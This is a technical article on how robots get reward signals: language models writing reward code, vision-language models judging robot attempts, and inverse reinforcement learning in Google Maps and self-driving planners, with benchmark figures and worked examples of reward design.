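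General-purpose robots have only begun to reach customers. In October 2025 the company 1X started taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid, and said that its staff could operate the robot remotely for chores it had not yet learned. Such sessions also produce demonstrations. In February 2026 Physical Intelligence described work with Weave Robotics, which makes a laundry-folding robot. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports the company's figure that the robot, running on a π model, worked without help 92% of the time. That trial took place at a commercial cleaner's, where the light, the table and the kind of work vary much less than in a family's living room.

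Robot makers publish little about how they train the robots they sell, so some of those robots may be trained partly with IRL. In the systems they have described, the robot copies demonstrations, and any further reward comes from written rules or from people's judgments of its work. The forecast that people would find it easier to demonstrate a task than to write a reward for it has held up well, since companies now pay for thousands of hours of demonstrations. The published record on household robots does not support the second part of the forecast, that robots would infer their objectives from those demonstrations.

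There is even less sign of robots that learn human values by watching people go about their lives. The closest case is π0.7, which Ai and colleagues trained partly on videos of people doing chores. The model learned from them how tasks look and how hands move, but it was not trained to infer what the people were trying to achieve or avoid. A person can also coach π0.7 aloud through a new job, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, and the company can then train a further policy on the coaching. That makes the robot better at following the coach's steps, but if she comes home with a takeaway, it still has no way to infer that she no longer wants the potato.

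Russell was right that companies would pay to make robots behave as customers want. The Berkeley centre had been funded by grants, whereas Physical Intelligence lists Jeff Bezos, OpenAI and several venture capital firms among its backers. The company plans to sell ready-made models to other robot makers, much as software firms already rent language models (Physical Intelligence, 2026). In October 2026 it opened a trial service that lets these robot makers add their own data. So far, those customers are paying for robots that fold shirts properly and do not stop halfway. The case of a robot putting the cat in the oven has not yet arisen, because few of these robots cook unsupervised.

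## How do language models write reward functions for robots?

Copying demonstrations works only when people can give good ones. A person can steer a robot arm to a coffee cup by remote control, but nobody can control all twelve joints of a four-legged robot while it runs. For tasks like running, researchers usually train a policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which requires a reward function. Since 2023, they have been able to have a language model write that function as code from a description of the task.

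### From a sentence to a trained policy

The best-known system of this kind is Eureka. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built it around GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model. It works like this:

1. The language model receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists what a reward can refer to, such as the positions of the robot's hand and the drawer.
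2. It writes 16 different reward functions. Some of them fail to run, but in every task Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 worked.
3. For each reward that runs, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy in the simulator.
4. A separate success measure, which a person has supplied, scores each policy.
5. The reward whose policy scored best goes back to the language model, with a record of how the success score and each part of the reward changed during training.
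6. The language model writes 16 revised versions, and the process returns to step 3.

Eureka runs five rounds from each of five fresh starts, so it can try up to 400 reward functions for one task. This is practical only because the simulator runs on graphics processors, which can make training up to a thousand times faster. When Ma and colleagues sent back only the success score instead of the full record in step 5, the average result on nine standard tasks fell by 28.6%.

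### A drawer in three attempts

Suppose the instruction is to open a drawer, and the hand of a simulated arm starts half a metre from the handle. Each attempt lasts 100 steps but ends early if the drawer is fully open. A language model might first write this:

```
openness = distance the drawer is out / its full length
reward   = openness
```

This reward matches the instruction but is nearly useless for training. An arm that moves at random rarely hooks the handle, so almost every attempt earns 0, and the algorithm cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) found in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* that when GPT-4 had to write a drawer reward in a single step, it often rewarded an open drawer but left out moving the hand to the handle.

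The training record shows openness stuck at 0, so the model adds a term for reaching:

```
closeness = 1 with the hand on the handle, less with distance
reward    = closeness + openness
```

The hand now learns to reach the handle, but the reward has a new flaw. Suppose it takes 20 steps to get there and 20 more to pull the drawer open. Pulling earns about 30 points over those last 20 steps, and then the attempt ends. Holding the handle without pulling earns one point in each of the 80 steps that remain. The robot therefore learns to hold a closed drawer. In the next record closeness is high, openness is near 0 and the success rate is 0%, which is enough to locate the problem. The third version pays for progress:

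```
progress = (closeness + openness) / 2
reward   = progress now - progress one step ago
if the drawer is fully open: add 10
```

Holding the closed drawer now earns about 0.5 in total, and opening it earns 11. Except for the discount factor, this is the reward shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999, with progress as the potential function.

### The first systems

In the earliest of these projects, *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3's answers, rather than code, as the reward for training a program to play negotiation games. They gave GPT-3 a description of what a user wanted from the program, asked whether the outcome of each game fitted it, and turned "yes" or "no" into a reward of 1 or 0. In one game the program had to accept or reject an offered share of some money. A single example with a short explanation was enough to train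 it to reject offers below the user's limit, even though the prompt never stated that limit. Without the explanation, GPT-3's accuracy fell by about 32% on average. Robot training takes a huge number of attempts, and querying GPT-3 after each one would be slow and expensive, whereas a reward function in code needs to be written only once.

Language to Rewards, which Yu and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, limited what the model could write. GPT-4 first filled in a template describing the movement, then turned the description into settings for a list of ready-made reward terms:

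R = −Σ wᵢ nᵢ(rᵢ)

Each rᵢ is the gap between a measurement, such as the height of the robot's body, and a target. The function nᵢ turns the gap into a penalty that is smallest when the gap is zero, and wᵢ is a weight. GPT-4 chose the targets and weights. A planner, rather than a trained policy, repeatedly worked out the best next movements under the reward, fast enough for a person to watch and comment. With four instructions, one user got a simulated four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk.

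Yu and colleagues tested their system on 17 tasks, using that robot and a simulated arm with a five-fingered hand. It reliably completed 90% of them. A rival system, in which GPT-4 combined ready-made movements without using a reward, completed 50%. They also had a real arm push and grasp objects, but had to add a reward term for steady motion because the hardware couldn't perform the planner's most extreme manoeuvres.

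*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) removed the list of ready-made terms and let GPT-4 write whatever reward code it needed, including rewards that change as a task moves from one stage to the next. On 13 of 17 simulated object-handling tasks, the policies did about as well as, or better than, those trained on expert-tuned rewards. Policies trained in the simulator also picked up and stacked cubes with a real arm. In one door-opening task, the generated reward beat the expert's partly because it left out the last stage, in which the robot steadies the door. This made the task easier to learn, but it is an improvement only if the user doesn't need the door steadied.

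Eureka's test was the largest, covering 29 tasks and ten kinds of simulated robot. It compared Eureka's rewards with those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed these experts on 83% of tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a normalised scale. The 83% seems to include ties, since the breakdown lists Eureka as equal to or better than the human reward on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other. The comparison favoured Eureka in one way, because it searched through hundreds of rewards for the highest score on the same success measure used to judge the results, while the experts' rewards stayed fixed. However, the training settings had been tuned to suit the experts' rewards.

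Ma and colleagues also started Eureka from the experts' own rewards, and it improved on even the poor ones. The researchers suspect that people generally know which variables matter but are less good at combining them. IRL started from much the same idea, but it took the weights from demonstrations, whereas Eureka gets them from a language model's guesses and a lot of trial and error.

### From the simulator to a real robot

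A reward that works in a simulator can be useless outside it. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) explain that a simulated robot can often score higher by straining its motors or moving unnaturally, so Eureka's search tends to discard rewards that penalize this. They asked GPT-4 to include terms for safe, smooth movement. They also had it choose how far to vary friction, motor strength and other simulated physics during training, so that the policy would cope with a world slightly different from the simulated one. To keep GPT-4's choices realistic, they first tested how much variation an early policy could handle.

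They tried the results on a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, which was supposed to walk at 2 metres per second along a five-metre track.

| Who wrote the reward | Who chose the variation in physics | Real speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Researchers | 1.32 |
| GPT-4, not asked for safety | No variation | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, asked for safety | No variation | 1.21 |
| GPT-4, asked for safety | Researchers | 1.35 |
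| GPT-4, asked for safety | GPT-4, average of 16 attempts | 1.66 |
| GPT-4, asked for safety | GPT-4, best of 16 attempts | 1.83 |

Adding the request for safety took the robot from being unable to walk to walking nearly as fast as it did with the human design. With the same variation in physics, GPT-4's reward and the researchers' reward gave almost the same speed, so most of DrEureka's lead came from how it varied the physics. The human design was also meant for a range of speeds, not just this one, and Ma and colleagues put little weight on which design did better.

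They then used DrEureka to train the robot to walk on top of an inflated yoga ball, a task for which nobody had published a reward. The robot stayed up for an average of 15 seconds in the laboratory, where a person held it on a loose strap, and for more than four minutes outdoors. The system could not predict which of its 16 policies would work best on the real robot, so the researchers had to try them all, which is acceptable with a small walking robot but less so with one that handles knives.

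### What studies from 2025 and 2026 add

Later work has concentrated on the method's weak points. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, found that generated rewards vary greatly in their results and that the average one fails. Getting a good reward means running the process several times and keeping the best, which requires a measure of success to compare them.

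Eureka relies on a person to supply that measure. Measuring whether a drawer is open takes one line of code, but a measure of whether a room is tidy may be as hard to write as the reward itself. Cardenoso and Caarls therefore had language models derive the measure too, from a description of the system and the goal. They report results as good as Eureka's or better, and cheaper models did well when they had enough tries. The obvious risk is that a language model now writes both the reward and the measure, so one misreading could affect both. A model that interprets "open the drawer" as opening it a crack could write a reward for that and a measure that counts it as success.

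Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, address long tasks, for which a single reward function becomes complicated. Their language model splits the task into steps such as "move to object" and "grasp object" and writes a function that measures progress through them. The reward is the change in progress plus a bonus for success, as in the third drawer reward. On two difficult simulated tasks, lifting a peg upright and picking an object out of a hole, this method succeeded nearly every time, while the earlier methods they tested, including Text2Reward, succeeded less than 15% of the time. By the shaping theorem, a badly written progress function will not change which policy is best, though it can still slow training. All the experiments were in simulation, and the bonus depends on the simulator reporting success.

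*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes specific ways that model-written rewards go wrong and proposes simple checks to catch these errors during revision. Most of the results above came from GPT-4 and closely related models. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so faulty code and missing reward terms are probably rarer now. But better models still need a simulator, and many household tasks involve things that are hard to simulate well, such as wet cloth, food and people.

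### Which of IRL's difficulties remain

Reward code avoids IRL's two biggest obstacles. It requires no demonstrations, and because nothing has to be inferred from behaviour, it requires no theory of how people make mistakes. The owner who never sent her vacuum robot behind the sofa can ask for a clean floor there. People can also read the code. Ma and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both contrast this with IRL, whose later versions produce neural networks that people can't inspect in the same way.

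Instructions in language are still ambiguous, because a sentence fits many reward functions, much as a demonstration does. When Xie and colleagues asked for a simulated "ant" to lie down, it lay the wrong way up, which the instruction had not ruled out. In another of their examples, a robot told to open a cabinet may pull on the edge of the door instead of the handle and damage both the furniture and itself. In each case one more sentence from the user is enough to correct the reward, which is much less work than providing a new set of demonstrations. But the user has to notice the problem first, and some wishes are hard to put into words, such as Yu and colleagues' example of asking a robot to walk gracefully.

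A robot can still exploit a wrong reward, like the vacuum robot that dumps its dirt. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey about training language models rather than robots, points out that every term added to speed up learning gives the policy something new to exploit. The second drawer reward is an example. Reading its code is of limited help, because both terms look sensible and the fault appears only when somebody adds up the points.

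Like IRL's feature lists, reward code can refer only to things the robot can measure. In a simulator, the exact position of the drawer handle is a variable, but in a kitchen the robot has to estimate it. In tests on real arms, Xie and colleagues used a depth camera and software that picks out objects in an image, while Yu and colleagues stuck a printed marker on the table. Some newer methods avoid such variables by having a model judge the robot's camera images directly.

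### The method it displaced

Reward code written by language models competes mainly with rewards written by people. Eureka, Text2Reward and DrEureka all compared their rewards with human-written ones, and none included an IRL method in the comparison. Engineers did not use IRL for these simulated tasks, so language models that take over the work are not replacing it.

As far as anyone can tell, language models have not yet taken over most of the work of writing rewards. Ma and colleagues cite a 2023 poll of people who research or use reinforcement learning, in which 92% said they designed rewards by manual trial and error and 89% said the resulting rewards were not the best possible. The poll covered reinforcement learning in general and predates Eureka. No later figures for simulated locomotion seem to exist, but indirect evidence suggests that hand-written rewards are still normal there.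 Popular simulators come with walking tasks that include working rewards written by researchers. People have also had years to refine walking rewards, whose terms for speed, balance and effort carry over from one robot to the next. A language model saves the most labour on new tasks, such as the yoga ball task.

The amount of labour also depends on how many tasks a robot has to do. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) classes Eureka, Text2Reward and Language to Rewards as methods that produce separate code for each task. For hundreds of household tasks, engineers would have to generate and check hundreds of rewards, and usually train as many policies. The vision-language-action models described in the last section can learn many tasks within one policy, which may be one reason reward code has had more impact on walking robots and dexterous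 hands than on robots that do chores.

### Does text teach a model what people want?

The fourth claim was that books, films and the web would supply the evidence about what people value. Language models learn mostly from such material. Kwon and colleagues make a similar argument for their method, that training on large amounts of text gives a model common-sense expectations about human behaviour. In their tests, GPT-3 could identify which outcomes of simple games satisfied well-known ideas of fairness, given a definition of each idea but no examples.

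In the robot studies, however, the models mostly use facts about the world, which help them write a reward for a goal that somebody has already set. GPT-4 knew that a robot told in the early morning to head towards the sun should face east. It chose a low range for the bounciness of surfaces, explaining that the robot's task did not involve bouncing. We can infer little from these examples about whether GPT-4 would choose sensibly between a quick job and a careful one.

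When the experiments involved a choice of that kind, people usually had to make it. Ma and colleagues had to ask for safety before the real Go1 could walk. In an earlier test with a simulated humanoid, Eureka's success measure had produced a fast but unattractive running gait, so a person replaced the automatic record with written comments on the running style. The revised humanoid ran slightly slower and more steadily, and a large majority of the 20 people who compared videos of the two gaits preferred the new one. GPT-4 had presumably read a great deal about how people run, and it could turn the comments into code at once. This suggests that it understood the preference, but the search had selected for speed.

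The fourth claim therefore has some support. Text written for other purposes shapes these rewards without IRL, and it provides broad enough knowledge to cover tasks that nobody prepared the model for. But the evidence comes from research robots and simulators, and it is stronger for knowledge of how to do a task than for knowledge of what people would want when they haven't said.

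## How well do vision-language models judge what a robot has done?

A robot that practises a task needs someone or something to judge each attempt. In a real kitchen, people usually have to do this, as they did while π\*0.6 practised making espresso. A vision-language model (VLM) could do it instead, using the camera images and the instruction to produce a score. One VLM can judge any task that somebody can describe in a sentence, whereas reward code has to be written separately for each task.

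In a November 2026 survey, Liang and colleagues count 114 methods of roughly this kind. They list inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and writing rewards by hand among the ways researchers obtained rewards before large pretrained models came into use. They tested 27 evaluators on videos of real robots and found that the best are good at ranking finished attempts but poor at following an attempt as it happens.

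### From pictures to a number

The simplest method measures how well an image matches a sentence. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned images. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, u, and the other turns a sentence into a list, v. Training makes the lists similar when the sentence describes the image. The reward is their cosine similarity:

R = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Given the sentence "the mug is on the shelf", CLIP should score an image of a mug on a shelf higher than one of a mug on the table. In practice the scores are noisy. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* that the scores depend heavily on how the user words the task and how closely the robot's images resemble CLIP's training images.

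Larger VLMs can answer questions about what they see. RL-VLM-F, a method from 2024, uses one to judge which of two images is closer to the goal, then trains a small reward network on the answers with the preference formula that T-REX used. The small network supplies the rewards while the robot practises, so the VLM does not have to examine every moment of practice. But each comparison provides little information, and when two attempts are equally bad, the VLM often picks one as better anyway. RL-VLM-F lets the VLM answer "unsure" and discards those pairs, which wastes the queries.

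Luu and colleagues instead ask the VLM to rate one attempt at a time, on a scale such as "very bad" to "very good". Early in training almost every attempt is bad, so a reward network that learns from the raw ratings tends to predict "bad" for everything. They therefore include every rating in each batch of training data, give rare ratings more weight, and use an error measure that is less affected by wrong labels.

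Many recent systems train the VLM itself to be a better judge. Some estimate progress, usually as a number between 0 and 1 for each moment of the video. Others give the whole attempt one grade at the end.

### Where the training labels come from

A judge needs to learn from videos that already have scores. The large robot collections consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and hardly anyone has scored them frame by frame, so researchers often take the score from the clock. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, pick 11 evenly spaced frames from each video and label them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Their videos come from 24 sources, including robots, people handling objects, and simulators. From these labels they trained three versions of Qwen3-VL, an open VLM. One estimates progress, another decides which of two frames is closer to the goal, and a third decides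 whether the task is finished. (This uses demonstrations, but Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, distinguish it from IRL, because the score measures advancement and does not have to explain the demonstrator's behaviour.)

Elapsed time is a crude measure of progress. If a demonstrator spends the first ten seconds of a 20-second video trying to grip a mug, the frame at ten seconds gets a label of 0.5, although the mug hasn't moved. The labels also never fall, so the model gets no examples of progress being lost.

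One remedy is to play part of a video backwards and lower the progress labels as it plays, which is easy but unrealistic. A dropped mug falls and may roll away, whereas a reversed video of a robot picking up a mug shows the robot lowering it neatly to the table. Wang and colleagues instead used real mistakes, from a collection of 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles. During a mistake, their label falls at most as fast as it had been rising. Suppose progress has reached 0.40, rising by 0.001 per frame, when the robot drops a bottle. At the maximum rate, a mistake lasting 100 frames lowers the label to 0.30, after which it climbs to reach its planned value at the end of that stage. The size of the fall is a convention, someone has to find and mark each mistake, and the collection covers only two tasks.

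In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) create examples of failure from videos of successful attempts, without filming anything new. They grade each attempt from 1, for no useful change, to 5, for a final state that meets every requirement. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets a 5 for that instruction. Language models then propose other instructions for the same video. "Place pepper in the shelf" gets partial credit, because the robot did move the pepper, and "clean the pot on the stove" gets a 1. The researchers also cut videos short, so that the robot stops before it has finished. A VLM checks the examples and rejects those whose grade doesn't fit.

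They added attempts from RoboArena, a project in which people score robot policies on real tasks, so the training data included some natural failures. Even so, removing the manufactured failures raised the average error of the smaller of their two models from 0.85 of a grade to 1.45. But a swapped instruction mostly trains the model to detect that the robot did a different task. As Liang and colleagues point out, it doesn't train the model to detect when a robot does the right task but puts the object in the wrong place.

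Robometer, another system from 2026, learned from more than a million recordings on 21 robot platforms, including failed and clumsy attempts. Labelling progress by elapsed time makes little sense for a failed attempt, so Robometer also learns from comparisons of which attempt at the same task went better. It estimates progress at each frame, whether the robot has succeeded, and which of two attempts is preferable.

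### Does a better judge train a better robot?

Lee and colleagues first checked this in simulation, on three object-handling tasks, by training a VLM to score attempts and using its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. Robots learned more slowly from a judge that answered only "success" or "failure" than from one that gave grades. The researchers also took copies of the judge from different stages of its training and measured how accurately each graded attempts it had not trained on. That accuracy correlated at 0.83 with the success of the robots trained on the copy's scores. This correlation is strong, but it may be weaker across different kinds of judge, because the copies all came from one model in one simulator.

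They then compared 22 models on 2,831 videos covering 14 types of robot, after people had checked every grade. They measured how far each model's grades were from the correct ones on average. If all five grades were equally common, a program that always answered 3 would be off by 1.2. Their larger model, RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.67, GPT-5 mini by 0.69, GPT-5 by 0.81 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained specially for robotics, by 0.91. The worst model was off by 1.61. The lead over GPT-5 mini is tiny, and OpenAI and Google have released much stronger models since. RoboReward 8B was also uneven, with an average error of 1.39 on videos of one two-armed robot.

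The real-robot test is more informative. A robot arm, starting with a policy that rarely succeeded, practised two tasks it had not trained on, and one of three judges graded each attempt when it ended. Lee and colleagues then ran 20 trials of each resulting policy.

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey moved onto towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
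| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

With RoboReward, the robot made most of the improvement that it made with a person judging it, and nobody had to write a reward for either task. The difference between 80% and 90% success on the drawer task is only two of 20 trials. The tasks were short, at most 70 steps, and Lee and colleagues leave longer tasks with several stages to future work.

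Wu and colleagues tried progress scores on longer simulated tasks, where the policy started with a success rate of 55.6%. Practice with their progress model raised this to 58.9%, and practice with Robometer raised it to 57.4%, while practice with RoboReward lowered it to 53.4%. The simulator's own reward produced 60.7%. They trained one policy with each reward, and repeated evaluations of the same policy typically varied by about two percentage points, so the ranking is uncertain. The comparison also put RoboReward at a disadvantage, because Lee and colleagues had designed it to grade finished attempts and here it had to supply a score every ten steps.

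Their results on physical robots were better. They recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks, scored them with the progress model, and retrained the policy to copy the high-scoring attempts more often and ignore the low-scoring ones. Success rose on all four tasks, including from 43% to 55% for stacking a can on a cube and from 8% to 88% for pulling a tissue out of its box. When they scored the attempts with the same VLM without its special training, success rose on two tasks and fell on the other two. Success at opening a drawer fell from 47% to 18%, because inaccurate scores can lead the policy to copy the wrong attempts.

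### Picking out the good attempts

Liang and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,117 videos of policies running on real robots, covering 52 tasks and five kinds of robot. The failures occurred naturally, and the researchers kept each attempt whole, including retries and recoveries. Annotators marked when each part of the task was completed, lost or regained. A program turned these marks into a ground-truth score over time, which falls when the robot undoes its work. In one attempt, a robot puts a book on a shelf and then sweeps the whole shelf off the table, so the score drops to zero.

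The best evaluators did well when they only had to compare attempts by their final scores. In 28 tasks, some attempts got further than others, and choosing at random would pick the most complete one 44% of the time. The attempt that GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, scored highest was the most complete 85% of the time. For TOPReward, which scores an attempt by the probability a VLM gives to a particular answer, the figure was 38%, worse than chance.

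Final scores also work as a filter. Liang and colleagues ranked the attempts by score and kept the top tenth. Every attempt they kept using Robometer's scores was fully complete, as were 93% of those kept using RoboReward's, compared with 47% of a random selection. A company training a policy on thousands of hours of recorded successes and failures could use either model to remove most of the failures.

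### Noticing when progress is undone

Liang and colleagues also checked whether each evaluator's score moves in the right direction from one second to the next. They used the 17,381 moments at which the true score changed. It rose at 90.2% of them and fell at 9.8%, so a program that always answers "rising" is right nine times out of ten and useless as a monitor. They therefore used measures that give falls their full weight:

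- Recall of falls is the share of true falls that the evaluator reports.
- Precision is the share of reported falls that are true.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.
- Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for rises and the F1 for falls.

The program that always answers "rising" has an F1 of 0.949 for rises and 0 for falls, for a macro-F1 of 0.474. The table compares it with some of the evaluators. The researchers questioned general-purpose models in two ways, showing them either the whole video or two neighbouring images at a time.

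| Evaluator | Recall of falls | Precision of falls | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "rising" | 0% | – | 0.474 |
| RoboReward 4B | 4.4% | 20.9% | 0.241 |
| Robometer | 26.3% | 18.1% | 0.554 |
| VLAC-Cut, trained on failures and recoveries | 26.8% | 27.6% | 0.596 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole video | 23.7% | 69.7% | 0.624 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 24.4% | 73.6% | 0.553 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, two images | 35.5% | 32.6% | 0.632 |

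The evaluator in the last row has the highest macro-F1 of any that works from a single camera, but it still misses nearly two thirds of the falls. A few specialised models catch about half, but only because they report falls constantly. RynnValue 4B, for example, catches 51%, but about 85% of the falls it reports are false. RoboReward, which filtered whole attempts so well, uses five grades so coarse that its score stays the same at 73% of the moments. The test counts an unchanged score as a miss whether the true change was a rise or a fall.

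These figures probably understate a little how well the models detect falls. About half of the true falls mark the end of a failed attempt, such as a grasp that closes on nothing. The scoring program gives temporary credit while the robot is trying and withdraws it afterwards, so a model that never gave credit for trying would be counted as missing a fall. The 66 falls in which the robot lost something it had achieved, like the book on the shelf, are a better test. Robometer detected 55% of them, one version of a model called Robo-Dopamine 68%, VLAC-Cut 15%, and RoboReward none.

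Many of the scores seem to track elapsed time. In 131 attempts the robot either lost progress or never finished, so elapsed time was a poor guide to achievement. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the score matched elapsed time better than the true state of the task in most of these attempts. Training on labels based on elapsed time would be expected to have this effect, although some general-purpose models behaved the same way. A common older test cannot detect the problem because it checks only whether scores rise during successful videos, so a program that ignores the images and reports elapsed time gets a perfect result.

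### The wrong basket and the hidden drawer

Placing an object carefully in the wrong basket is harder to recognize as a setback than dropping it, because it looks just like success unless the judge checks the destination against the instruction. General-purpose models caught between 4% and 35% of the 54 setbacks that followed a wrong placement when judging pairs of images, and at most 6% when judging whole videos. In one video, the robot releases a product into the wrong basket, and the score from Claude Opus 5.5 keeps rising to full marks.

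Final scores were more discriminating. Liang and colleagues took 34 attempts in which the robot had made the right movements without the right effect, or had broken some condition of the task, and counted how many scored as high as a typical completed attempt. Only 6% did with GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% with Robometer, but 50% did with VLAC-Cut, even though it was the best specialised single-camera model at detecting falls overall.

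A judge can also fail because the camera doesn't show what matters. About a third of the videos gave only partial evidence. In one example, a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 when it judged the video from the front camera, but 0.04 when it judged the video from the robot's wrist camera, which could not see into the drawer. A score of 0.04 means that the robot has hardly started, whereas a person watching the wrist video would say that she couldn't tell.

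None of the 27 evaluators could report that the view was insufficient. When they compared two images at a time, six of the seven general-purpose models reported progress at more than half of the moments in 22 videos that showed nothing of the task. The test is partly responsible, because its instructions allowed only "closer" or "further" as an answer. When the same models scored whole videos, they kept their scores nearly constant, which is a sensible response. General-purpose models might well report an insufficient view if the instructions allowed it. The specialised models cannot, because they always return a score.

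Extra cameras help. On attempts with images from three cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's macro-F1 rose from 0.635 when it compared images from one camera to 0.727 when it compared images from all three.

### What these judges are good enough for

The best models can already judge well enough to choose the best of several attempts or clean up a collection of recordings. These tasks only require ranking the attempts correctly, and an occasional mistake does little harm. Using a model's scores to train a robot is more demanding, because reinforcement learning searches for any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that the model scores highly by mistake. Liang and colleagues cite CriticHack, a 2026 study by Luo and colleagues, in which training against a fixed learned reward could increase both the robot's successes and the number of times it handled the wrong object.

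RoboReward's results show that practice can still work for short tasks graded at the end. A reward at every moment, or an alarm that stops the robot when something goes wrong, needs an evaluator that detects setbacks, and none in the benchmark does so reliably. A cautious builder can keep a person involved. Reward-DAgger, another recent system, uses Robometer's scores to determine when to request human help.

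A VLM judge has the same advantage over IRL as reward code, because the owner can say what she wants instead of demonstrating it. But it judges only whether the robot has done what she said. RoboReward's rubric grades the final state, so a robot that puts a mug on the shelf but chips it slightly on the way could still earn a 5. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy found on a real robot that learned reward models gave too much credit to unsafe behaviour that people rejected. IRL was supposed to learn trade-offs such as how gently to handle a mug, or how much noise to make while somebody is asleep, from watching people. A VLM may know a good deal about such things from its training, but these benchmarks mostly test whether it can tell that a task has been completed.

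## Where is inverse reinforcement learning still used, and do the newer methods count as a form of it?

IRL is still used to learn trade-offs that people make every day but would struggle to put into words, such as whether to save two minutes by taking a bumpy road. The largest published example is in Google Maps. Some planners for self-driving cars also use it, and a few robot projects of 2026 have gone back to learning rewards from a handful of demonstrations. Some researchers would also count the training of chatbots as IRL, which would make it one of the most widely used methods in AI.

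### Routes in Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), researchers at Google worked on the problem that Ziebart and colleagues had studied with 25 taxi drivers. Their road network had about 200 million states, one for each road segment, and they trained on 110 million routes that people had travelled using the app's navigation. They wanted the app to suggest the route a traveller would take. The existing system started from predicted travel time and added penalties that engineers had hand-tuned for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

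Maximum entropy IRL is slow on a network of this size, while maximum margin planning is fast but handles noisy behaviour poorly. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) combines the two. From each point on a recorded route, the algorithm calculates probabilities for the next ten steps, allowing for imperfect choices, and then assumes that the driver takes the best route for the rest of the trip. The paper compares this to the way people plan the next hour in detail and the next five years only roughly. A horizon of ten steps gave the best routes and cut training time considerably, but training the worldwide model still took 1.4 years of graphics-processor time.

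The table shows how often the suggested route exactly matched the one that people drove, in nine test cities.

| What sets the cost of a road | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Predicted travel time | 40.3% |
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| IRL, weighted sum of features | 45.5% |
| IRL, neural network | 46.3% |
| IRL, separate adjustment for every road segment | 49.3% |
| IRL, neural network plus separate adjustments | 50.3% |

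Worldwide, the last version matched 49.6% of drives, compared with 42.8% for the hand-tuned system, a relative improvement of about 16%. For scooters and other two-wheelers, the improvement was about 24%, although Google did not have worldwide data for them.

A reward suits this job better than a copied policy because every destination is a different task. A road's reward stays the same wherever the driver is going, so the algorithm has to learn it only once. A policy stored as a table would need a separate set of entries for each of 200 million destinations. Google can also calculate the reward of every segment in advance, store the results and answer each request with an ordinary route-finding search. Ng and Russell argued for learning rewards because they are succinct and transferable, and both properties are useful in this commercial product.

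The transfer has limits, though. Most of the gain over the hand-tuned system came from the separate adjustments, which don't help on roads that nobody in the data has used. A part of the model that had learned from one region did worse when the researchers tested it on another.

Some of the rewards the model learned also correct mistakes in the map rather than reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the old system sent drivers on a long detour because the map marked a gated road as private. The gate is almost never closed, so drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a high reward for that segment.

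*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that matching people's paths is not the same as recovering their preferences. A driver who seems to avoid a toll road may dislike the toll, but she may also have to drop a child at school by a certain time, or her GPS record may have a gap. A flexible reward function can fit all of these as if they were preferences. The travellers in Google's data were also getting directions from the app, and some of them presumably just followed those directions. These problems matter little for suggesting a route tomorrow, but they would matter to a city that wanted to predict the effect of a new toll.

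No fuller public account of Google's system seems to have appeared since 2023, and Tran and colleagues still cite the system as the example of large-scale industrial use.

### Self-driving cars

A self-driving car can usually find several safe ways to drive the next few seconds, and it must pick the one a good driver would choose. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a planner, DriveIRL, in which one component generates possible trajectories, another rejects the unsafe ones, and a third scores the rest. Only the scoring component uses IRL. DriveIRL drove on the Las Vegas Strip, where it faced cars cutting in, sudden braking and cluttered hotel pick-up zones. Its developers call it the first learned planner to control a car in dense city traffic using IRL.

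Scoring a short list also removes most of the computation IRL requires, because Z in the maximum entropy formula becomes a sum over a few candidates instead of every path the car could take.

*TreeIRL* (2025) describes a later planner that finds its candidates by tree search, which is similar to the lookahead Russell recommended in 2020, and uses IRL to tell good outcomes from bad ones. The paper reports tests on Hyundai IONIQ 5 self-driving cars on public roads in Las Vegas, and in a simulator with more than 600 scenarios based on events that had been difficult for the cars. More than half of the scenarios concerned jerky driving, harsh braking or staying too far behind the car in front. A car can do all three without hitting anything or breaking a traffic rule, and it is hard to specify exactly how much of each is too much.

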